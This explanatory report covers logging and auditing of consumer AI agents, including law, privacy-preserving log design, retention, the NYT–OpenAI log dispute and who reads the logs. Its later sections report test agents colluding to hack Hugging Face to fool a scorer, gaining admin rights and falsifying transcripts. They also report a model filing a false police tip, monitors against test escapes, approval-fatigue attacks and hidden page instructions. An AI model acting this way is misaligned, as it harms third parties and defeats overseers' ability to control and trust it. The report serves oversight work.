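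Neither law requires an operator to log what its agent did. UETA lets a party prove in any manner whose act the order was, and a log would matter as evidence of that.

An EU buyer can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so she wouldn't need a record of the agent's conduct to undo the purchase. She may have to pay to return the goods, and some purchases are excluded. The right wouldn't have helped the traveller with the business-class ticket, for instance, because it doesn't cover passenger transport.

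### Errors in payments

US payment law requires banks to investigate certain errors, whether or not the card networks' rules also provide a refund. Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under both, customers generally have 60 days from the statement to report an error. The result for the racket order depends on who made the mistake.

| Complaint | Debit card, Regulation E | Credit card, Regulation Z |
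|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered at $320 despite a $300 limit | Probably not an error | Probably not an error, if the agent appeared to have authority |
| The shop charged $320 for a $280 order | Error | Error |
| The shop promised Friday but delivered on Monday | Not an error | Error, as late delivery |
| The racket is flimsy | Not an error | Not an error once she has accepted it |

Under Regulation E, a payment isn't unauthorized if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it. According to the official commentary, if she lends her card to a relative or colleague who then exceeds the authority given, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use the account. An agent that overspends is a similar case, but the rule refers to a "person", and a lawyer could dispute whether that covers a program or the company behind it.

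Regulation E gives customers a limited right to records. A bank that finds no error must explain its decision and, if the customer asks, supply copies of the documents it relied on. Those would normally be the bank's own payment records, which wouldn't include her limit unless somebody had sent the bank her mandate.

### Whom the duties serve

The rules fit only unevenly into a scheme in which logging duties serve operators and authorities, access rights serve the people about whom decisions are made, and the user who gives the instructions has only contract and consumer law to rely on.

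| Rule | Whom it mainly serves | Use to the racket buyer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers, deployers and authorities | None, since her agent isn't high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by high-risk systems | None |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone whose data a company holds | A copy of her data, if it still exists |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to automated decisions | Doubtful |
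| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | None |
| California's rules on automated decisions | People seeking loans, jobs, homes and similar | None |
| CCPA right to know | California residents | A copy of her data, if the operator is covered |
| Regulations E and Z | Bank and card customers | Correction of some errors, and the bank's documents |

The description is wrong about business users, because a firm that gives instructions to a high-risk agent is its deployer and therefore the party that Article 12 benefits. The Act also requires the provider's instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A recruitment agency could use the logs to check whether its agent had ignored an order not to filter applicants by age.

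General access rights give a consumer a real but limited way to see her own data. However, no law requires anyone to create a usable record of an ordinary errand that an agent runs for her, or to keep that record in a form she can verify.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is a partial exception. It treats software as a product, and the damage it covers includes the destruction or corruption of data that a person doesn't use professionally. If an email agent deleted a user's private archive and she presented a plausible claim, a court could order the operator to disclose relevant evidence. If the operator refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. Overpaying for a racket wouldn't qualify, because financial loss alone isn't covered.

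An older body of law comes closer to what the racket buyer wants. A human agent who spends money for someone else generally has to account for it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, includes a duty to keep and render accounts of money paid out on another person's behalf. Section 666 of the German Civil Code requires someone who carries out a task for another to report on its progress and account for it afterwards. Both duties are owed to the person who gave the instructions, and neither depends on a high-risk classification or on a decision about that person.

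A program can't owe legal duties, so the buyer would have to show that the operator had agreed to act for her. The operator would probably argue that it had only supplied a tool, and its terms of service may include the same claim. The Restatement also allows the parties to vary the duty to account by agreement.

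## Why do users not simply receive the logs?

An operator doesn't need a new law to send the racket buyer her agent's log with the order confirmation. Some business customers can already download such records, but consumers mostly can't. Operators have good reasons for caution, though several of these are better reasons to design the log carefully than to withhold it.

### Other people's data, and the user's own

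A log of an email agent's work contains other people's messages. If the agent arranges a dinner, its full log may include one friend's new address and another friend's medical diet, and neither friend agreed to that. The log also records the user's own life in detail. After a year of errands, it would show what she bought, whom she wrote to, when she was away and which doctors she saw. An operator can fairly argue that such a file is dangerous, because a thief or a controlling partner who got into her account could download it all at once.

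Privacy is a strong argument against giving the log to anyone other than the user, but a weaker one against giving it to her, since the operator already has the record and her friends' messages are already in her mailbox. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect, keep and redact evidence, and some parts of that constraint are easy to meet. The log can identify a message by its number and hash and leave the text in the mailbox. The operator can also ask for her fingerprint again before each download.

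Zhang proposes storing the whole log on users' own hardware, and argues that they have a right to it because they have a right to see the data a company holds about them. Local storage also avoids putting everyone's records in one place, which would tempt attackers. But users then have to look after the logs themselves, and Zhang's system covers only agents that run on their own machines.

### Erasing part of a permanent log

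A hash chain makes every change visible, including a lawful deletion. If a user's friend asks the operator to erase her address and the operator deletes the entry, the chain breaks just as it would after a forgery. EU law lets people have their data erased in many situations, so an operator could object that it can't promise both a permanent log and lawful deletion. The right has exceptions, such as for data that a company needs for a legal claim, which narrow the conflict, and good design can narrow it further.

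The simplest design, which resembles Sharif's draft, keeps only hashes in the chain and stores the text in a separate database. The operator can later delete an entry's text and leave its hash, so the chain still passes its test. The hash then shows that the entry existed, but nobody can tell from it what the agent did.

Deleting a key has much the same effect and works better when copies of the log sit in many backups. The operator encrypts the records of each errand with a separate key and erases that key on request, which makes every copy unreadable. The operator has to find only one short key rather than every copy of the records, but they would become readable again if a forgotten copy of the key turned up or someone later broke the encryption.

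Neither method lets an auditor check the price after the friend's address has gone. Redactable records do. The operator hashes each field separately, together with some random data, and then hashes the results to get the hash of the entry. Suppose the racket was a present, and the person who received it wants her details removed (the short hashes are invented):

```
field         text                        field hash
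action        place_order racket-5512     a91c
total         259.00                      4be7
deliver to    [erased]                    d302
gift note     [erased]                    77f0

entry hash    H(a91c, 4be7, d302, 77f0) = c85e
```

An auditor can hash the total again, get 4be7, combine it with the other three field hashes and get c85e, which matches the log. The auditor can still check the $300 limit and can see the two gaps. Another technique, the chameleon hash, lets whoever holds a secret key replace an entry without changing its hash. That hides the gap, so it is a poor choice for a log whose operator holds the key.

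Whether the leftover hash is personal data depends on who has it and what else they have. Anyone with a list of email addresses could match a plain hash to an address on the list by hashing each one and comparing the results. The EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in 2025 that pseudonymised data can be personal for a party able to identify the person without being personal for everyone who receives it. By that reasoning, a field hash is probably personal data for an operator that still has the text, and a checkpoint covering thousands of entries probably isn't for an outside witness. When the operator erases a field, it should also erase the random data that was hashed with it, because someone with that data could keep testing guesses against the hash.

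All of these methods could also help an operator destroy evidence against itself and claim that a privacy request required it. The log should therefore record each deletion, along with the reason and the signed request. The operator should also specify in advance which fields it may erase, and these should not include the price.

### Trade secrets and security

A full log would include the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives its model, which may contain months of work on how to compare products or handle a difficult shop. It would also reveal the agent's defences. An attacker who hid instructions in a hundred product pages could read in the log which ones the agent's filter had blocked, and under which rule, and would have a better chance on the next attempt.

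Logs can also contain passwords and access codes that the agent used, and the software around agents is often insecure. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. The scan examined code, so it doesn't show that anyone exploited them, but an operator could reasonably hesitate to store more secrets alongside such code.

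To check her order, the buyer needs only the action, its arguments, the result and the limits she set. If the agent tried an order for $304, her copy should contain "blocked, over your limit". If a security filter stopped a page, "blocked, security check" is enough for her, and the operator can keep the rule for an auditor. The operator can remove passwords before writing the entry. It can also record a salted hash of the system prompt, so a court could later confirm which version was in use. If she requests more under EU law, a regulator or court has to weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

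### What providers show of a model's reasoning

Model providers already separate what customers see from what they keep. Anthropic tells developers that the visible "thinking" text is a summary and never the raw chain of thought. The full reasoning comes back encrypted in a field called the signature, which the developer's program must return unchanged when the conversation continues. Claude Mythos Preview leaves out even the summary unless the developer asks for it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary.

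OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of its developer guide that it doesn't expose raw reasoning, though developers could request a summary and receive the reasoning in encrypted form. Even requested summaries could be missing. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff explained that this was expected for some older models, particularly when a request included tools, which is when an auditor of agents would want a summary. However, developers can read the full reasoning of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss model, as a user noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

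A user can have the complete log file on her own disk and still be unable to read it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's programming agent to inspect its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. Anthropic holds the decryption key, and McCanna reports that full access requires an enterprise agreement.

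Such a file might still be useful in a dispute. If the user keeps the encrypted reasoning and the provider still has the key, a court could order the provider to decrypt it. The provider couldn't secretly substitute a different text, as long as the encryption protects against changes. However, nobody designed the signature field for this. Withheld reasoning also matters less to the racket buyer than a missing price or delivery date, because a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it acted.

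### How long providers keep the evidence

An operator that deletes data early has less to lose in a break-in, and privacy law discourages it from keeping personal data without a purpose. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), last updated that October, lists these default periods:

| Product | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | A chat that the user deletes leaves OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
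| ChatGPT Team | The same for deleted or unsaved chats, with each user in control |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period, and deleted chats go within 30 days |
| API, the interface for other companies' software | Inputs and outputs leave OpenAI's logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs |

Legal duties can override all of these except the last, which leaves nothing to keep. For ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, OpenAI also makes an exception for security.

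If the racket buyer's agent runs on the API, OpenAI deletes its copy of Monday's exchanges around 30 December. If her card statement arrives on 15 December, she has until 13 February to report an error, but for the last six weeks of that period OpenAI can't confirm what the agent received or wrote. The agent company may keep its own log for longer, under its own policy.

The operator could remedy this without keeping everyone's logs for longer. It could send her the log when the errand ends and then delete its own copy, or give her a button that freezes the record of a disputed order until the dispute is over. Such a hold would affect only that errand and the person who asked for it. The best-known dispute over AI logs shows what can happen when a court has no such narrow option.

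### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over their use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their work, but users kept deleting conversations, which OpenAI then removed from its systems as it had promised. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve the relevant conversations. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their content.

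On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise delete. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI began preserving deleted and temporary chats in mid-May but didn't tell users until 5 June. The order mainly affected people with ordinary accounts, since it didn't apply to Enterprise and Edu customers or those with zero data retention. Some of the affected users tried to intervene, but Wang ruled that they weren't parties to the case and could not object, according to TechRound.

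District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most users who delete chats surely have other reasons, but from the publishers' point of view, the deleted chats might not have been a random sample.

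The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named, which is much closer to a targeted hold.

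By then the publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, or 0.5% of its logs, and the publishers accepted. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI changed course in October 2025 and proposed to hand over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the publishers' works. Wang rejected this because conversations without any copied text are also relevant to whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

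OpenAI made a serious privacy argument. It pointed out, in a letter quoted by Willison (2025), that courts don't let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. Stein rejected the argument in January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections Stein relied on: the limited size of the sample, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could use the data.

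OpenAI had produced a first version of the sample in December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in it. That was over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

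In July the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that some deletions continued after the May order, forcing OpenAI to replace over a million conversations in the sample. And they say OpenAI told the court that searching the logs would be slow and costly when it already had search tools and a set of 78 million conversations without identifying details. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request.

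OpenAI has used the sample in its own defence. In an October brief, summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers had asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, because of the conversations missing from it. The wider case is now before Stein, whom the parties asked in September to decide the main questions without a trial. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

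The racket buyer's situation is simpler because she wants her own record, not a stranger's. But the case should make her cautious about two common assurances. If the operator promises to delete her data, a court order overrides that promise. If it promises that the evidence will be there when she needs it, that is true only if the operator hasn't deleted the evidence before anyone asks for it.

### One errand, several record-keepers

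Even a willing operator may not have the whole record. The racket errand could leave these traces, each under a number that only one company uses:

```
model provider    response 81f3-c0
agent company     run 4471
checkout tool     session 9c2e
shop              order 558-20931
card network      transaction 77410029
```

The agent company can't hand over a log it never had, and its contracts may forbid it to share another company's data. Someone who collected all five records would still have to match them by time and amount. That is easy for one $259 order but hard for a tool that handles hundreds of orders a minute, especially if the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds. Nian and colleagues expect this to be normal when several companies are involved. They add that people copy agents' output into reports and emails, which removes the information about where it came from.

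A shared identifier would solve the matching problem, but all five companies could use it to combine what they know about the buyer. Her app could avoid this by choosing a secret random number for each errand and giving each company a different identifier, computed as a hash of the secret and that company's name. Only the buyer could link the identifiers, and she could reveal the secret to an auditor if something went wrong. But every company would have to store its identifier, and a shop has little reason to add a field to help another company's customer.

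Until then, an operator can at least disclose the gaps. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short document supplied with an agent system. One of its questions is what happens when logs are missing, redacted or detached from the output they describe.

### What a million runs would cost to store

Storage is the least convincing reason not to give users the logs. Suppose a run produces 40 log entries of 1 KB each and makes 20 calls to the model, adding 60,000 tokens of new text in total, at about 4 bytes per token. The harness usually sends the conversation so far with every call, so an operator that stores each request in full saves the same text repeatedly, at an average of 30,000 tokens per call. Suppose also that the operator saves 30 screenshots of 500 KB each, and that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

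| What the operator keeps | Per run | Million runs | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entries only | 40 KB | 40 GB | $10 |
| All new text, once | 240 KB | 240 GB | $58 |
| Every model request in full | 2.4 MB | 2.4 TB | $576 |
| Screenshots | 15 MB | 15 TB | $3,600 |

Three copies of everything in the table would cost about $13,000 a year, or 1.3 cents per run. A hash for every entry would add only 1.3 GB in total. Real runs vary widely, and an agent that programs for a day would need far more space than one that runs a shopping errand. Even if the actual cost were ten times higher, storage would cost 13 cents for a $259 order.

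Staff time to handle requests for logs costs more than storage. If users asked about one run in a thousand and each request took an employee half an hour at $40 an hour, a million runs would lead to $20,000 of work. A download button would avoid this because no employee would have to handle the request. Removing identifying details doesn't have to take long either. The News Plaintiffs quote an estimate by OpenAI's witness that doing this for 20 million conversations would take one engineer a fifth of their time for three to four weeks, or three to four working days in total, plus computing costs.

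### Who benefits from the record

The larger expense for an operator is the refunds users could claim with the logs. Suppose its agent overspends by an average of $20 in 1% of a million runs. If every affected user had a clear log and asked for a refund, the operator would owe $200,000, many times the price of storage. Without a log, most of those users would never notice the overspending, and the rest would struggle to prove it. The operator would therefore be paying to create evidence against itself. In the US, it is generally lawful to delete logs routinely before any dispute arises, but deleting them after a lawsuit has begun can bring penalties of the kind the publishers are seeking.

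Logs can also protect an operator. If the shop charged the wrong amount, or the user set a limit of $350 and later remembered it as $300, the operator could use the log to show that the agent wasn't at fault. A company that offers refunds for agents' mistakes, as American Express does, needs a way to reject false claims. Engineers also need the logs, because a harness's record is the best guide to why a run failed. Many operators will therefore keep a log regardless of what they disclose to users.

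But an operator can get these benefits while keeping the log private and producing it only when doing so helps. The publishers accuse OpenAI of roughly this. They allege that it searched its API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after the lawsuit began, while maintaining that it couldn't search its logs for them. An operator that sent every user her log at the end of each run would give up that choice, because it would share the log before either side knew whom it favoured.

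Customers with bargaining power can demand the logs. Firms that use office agents already receive event logs and transcripts, and an operator that refused to supply them might lose the contract. Other customers want their records deleted. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, worried that the preservation order extended to the API traffic of paying customers, who might move to a provider that could still promise deletion. Both kinds of customer want control over the record and can pay for it.

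The racket buyer probably pays little or nothing for her shopping agent, and she is unlikely to choose an agent by the quality of its log. Banks are better placed to press for a good log on her behalf. Six banks have already called for an auditable record, and if a bank declined payments from agents without one, operators would have a commercial reason to keep it.

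## Who would read the logs, and would they notice a problem in time?

Even if banks persuaded operators to keep a good log of every errand, someone would have to read it early enough to act. The racket buyer can cancel a duplicate order only until the shop ships it, which may happen within hours. Someone who finds the duplicate in the log in February can only help her ask for a refund. In July 2026, agents at two leading AI developers did things that those developers noticed only days or months later.

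### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. They worked on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs that included the agents' unedited reasoning. From these they could work out when agents joined, which agents assigned work to others, and the reasons each gave for taking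 part.

The researchers also checked one record against the other by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Zhao recommends this kind of reconciliation, although here OpenAI supplied both records.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the researchers found was a small test and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. A checkpoint from 13 July, stored out of the agents' reach, would have let them check.

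The records were good enough to explain the attack afterwards but did not help anyone stop it. The dates below come from the same investigation and from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage in an internal OpenAI system, and a security investigation begins |
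| 6 | OpenAI replaces the system, which erases an earlier set of agents' messages |
| 7 | OpenAI lets the tests restart |
| 8 | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
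| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking the victim about an attack its own agents had carried out. It has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

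Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the delay unacceptable, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

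The police were in a weaker position than the racket buyer, because they had given no instruction and had no reason to expect an agent. They had the submitted form, but presumably could not tell from it whom to ask. Agents could identify themselves to the websites they visit. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, note that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, so a website can verify that they came from that agent. If the agent that sent the tip had signed it in this way, and the website had checked the signature, the police could have complained to Anthropic in July.

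### Too many transcripts to read

Developers produce far more logs than their staff could read. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search that found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet during a test.

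Software has to do most of this reading, and when problems are rare, even an accurate program can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a program scanned 481 million transcripts, found all four real cases, and wrongly flagged only one in a million harmless transcripts. It would still produce about 481 false alarms, and a person would have to go through about 120 of them for each real case.

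Anthropic has since moved some of the checking earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the program flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The credential provider's check on a mandate works similarly for the racket buyer's $300 limit. Both catch only problems that somebody anticipated, so people still need logs to find the others.

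The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review those investigations.

### How carefully people review what agents do

An operator could avoid some of these problems by asking the user to approve each step. But frequent prompts lead to careless approvals, a problem known as approval fatigue. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity told US officials that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. An attacker could exploit it by flooding a person with prompts or by getting the agent to present a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Microsoft argues that only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome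 should go to a human reviewer.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. These were mostly programmers sitting at a screen, so the figures are weak evidence about someone who tells an agent to order a racket and then leaves.

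The design of a warning also matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites, depending on the browser and the warning. The two browsers had different users, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the results show that people do not ignore every warning.

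This is encouraging for a log that highlights exceptions, such as a second order or a new account, but highlighting may make people less careful about everything else. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of the students a computer aid that pointed out most of the important events. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without the aid.

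Reading a log is different from flying a plane, and the students without an aid were at least paying attention, which a shopper with a 40-line log might not do. Without highlighted exceptions, she probably wouldn't read the log at all. Highlighting should therefore help her overall, as long as the software doesn't describe unmarked entries as safe.

### A receipt the buyer could read

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers build "user-facing audit interfaces" on top of their logs. It cites an earlier OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, a list of actions the user can check without having to approve each step as it happens.

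Bengio and colleagues separate this from legibility, which means that people can understand the agent's actions as well as reconstruct them. They ask developers to combine a summary of the agent's plan, the details of its tool calls and an indication of whether it complied with the rules. The company that deploys the agent should decide which actions are important enough to flag to the user as they happen. The recommendation leaves the layout open. For the racket errand, a receipt might look like this:

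```
YOU ASKED FOR         WHAT HAPPENED               RESULT        RECORDED BY
under $300 in total   card charged $259.00        within limit  bank
delivered by Friday   shop promised 4 December    not yet known agent's log
nothing flimsy        bought racket-5512          you decide    shop

YOU DID NOT ASK FOR
a store account in your name, opened at 10:01     [close account]

NOT COVERED
purchases from other shops
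```

Ordinary code should fill in this receipt from the log and the signed mandate. If the agent's own language model wrote it, the buyer would again be relying on the kind of summary that researchers have repeatedly found to be wrong. The "recorded by" column shows her which lines depend on the operator alone. Without the last line, a receipt with no warnings could persuade her that the agent had done nothing else.

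The receipt should reach her while she can still act on it. A message about the store account could wait until the evening, but a message about a second order should arrive immediately and include a way to cancel it. After delivery, the second line needs an update from the carrier.

Existing consumer agents mostly help users supervise them during a task. According to OpenAI's documentation, Operator, an early web-browsing agent, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required her to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, displayed a running description of its steps when it launched in July 2025 and let the user take over the browser. AutoGLM, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, works on cloud machines so that every action can be replayed.

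A replay is closer to what the buyer needs because she can watch it after she returns, but she would have to sit through the whole errand and compare each step with her instruction herself. A group of major Chinese developers has committed to going further by showing users the full chain of an agent's actions and flagging critical ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that showing the whole chain is not enough when users can't reasonably follow every step.

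### Who else could read the log

The buyer knows better than anyone what she meant by "nothing flimsy", but she may not notice a missing entry or know what a failed signature means. Other readers have more skill or more time, and each would need a different kind of access.

| Reader | Access it needs | Skill it needs | Reason to read | When it could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Her own receipt | Knowing what she wanted | Her money and her data | The same day, if she looks |
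| Software on her side | Her instruction and a log in a fixed format | Checking limits and signatures | Depends on who pays for it | Within seconds |
| Her bank | The payment and her signed limit | Checking mandates | Fewer disputes and losses | Before it pays |
| A consumer organization | Logs from many users | Statistics and testing | Its members' interests | After weeks or months |
| A paid auditor | The operator's logs and systems | Knowledge of agents and security | Its fee | On a schedule |
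| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Investigation and law | Its legal duty | Usually after months |

**Software on the user's side** could read every log as soon as an errand ended. It could check the price, shop, number of orders and delivery date with ordinary code, and use a language model only for wording such as "nothing flimsy". It should not have access to her card or accounts, because a log can contain text from a malicious web page, and the model might follow instructions hidden in that text.

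The METR investigation shows the risk of leaving too much of the reading to a model. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. The model also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

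The buyer should therefore prefer a checker built on a different company's model from the one that ran her agent. She should also care who pays for it, because an operator that supplied its own checker would have little reason to make it strict. A checker sold by subscription would give its maker a better reason to make it strict, but few people would pay for a subscription to protect a $259 order.

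A bank is better placed than most other readers to act in time, because it can refuse a payment. It already checks transactions for fraud, and it would need only the buyer's limit and the amount to stop a $320 charge that exceeded the limit. It would not see an unwanted store account or an email sent to the wrong client. The full log would show both, but it would also reveal a lot about a customer whose loan application the bank may later decide, so sharing only the signed limit is a better compromise.

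**A consumer organization** could look for patterns that no single customer would see, such as an agent that often picks products from one supplier. California law lets people authorize someone else to request their data from a company, so members could have the organization collect their records. But people are more likely to hand over a log after something has gone wrong, so the organization could use these logs to show that a problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

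An auditor can estimate how often an agent breaks its instructions by checking the logs of a random sample of runs. If the agent broke its instructions in 1% of runs, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one violation. If the rate were 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 runs for the same chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every violation and that the operator cannot influence which runs are sampled.

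A detailed audit can be expensive. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That works out to roughly $300 per transcript, more than the price of the racket. Those transcripts were often millions of words or word fragments long, so a shopping errand would cost far less to examine, but nobody would commission a detailed audit for a single order.

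The auditor's access also depends on the company it is auditing. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, though it agreed to let the researchers describe the terms of their engagement. METR took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An auditor hoping to renew a paid contract would face more pressure.

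**A regulator** can act without an invitation and order changes that protect every user, as CalPrivacy did when it told Hertz to test its opt-outs every quarter. But it can't read every shopper's log and would not want to, so it has to choose cases from complaints, company reports and its own tests. The Philadelphia police learned where their false tip had come from only when Anthropic told them, and a regulator would often have to wait for the same kind of notice.
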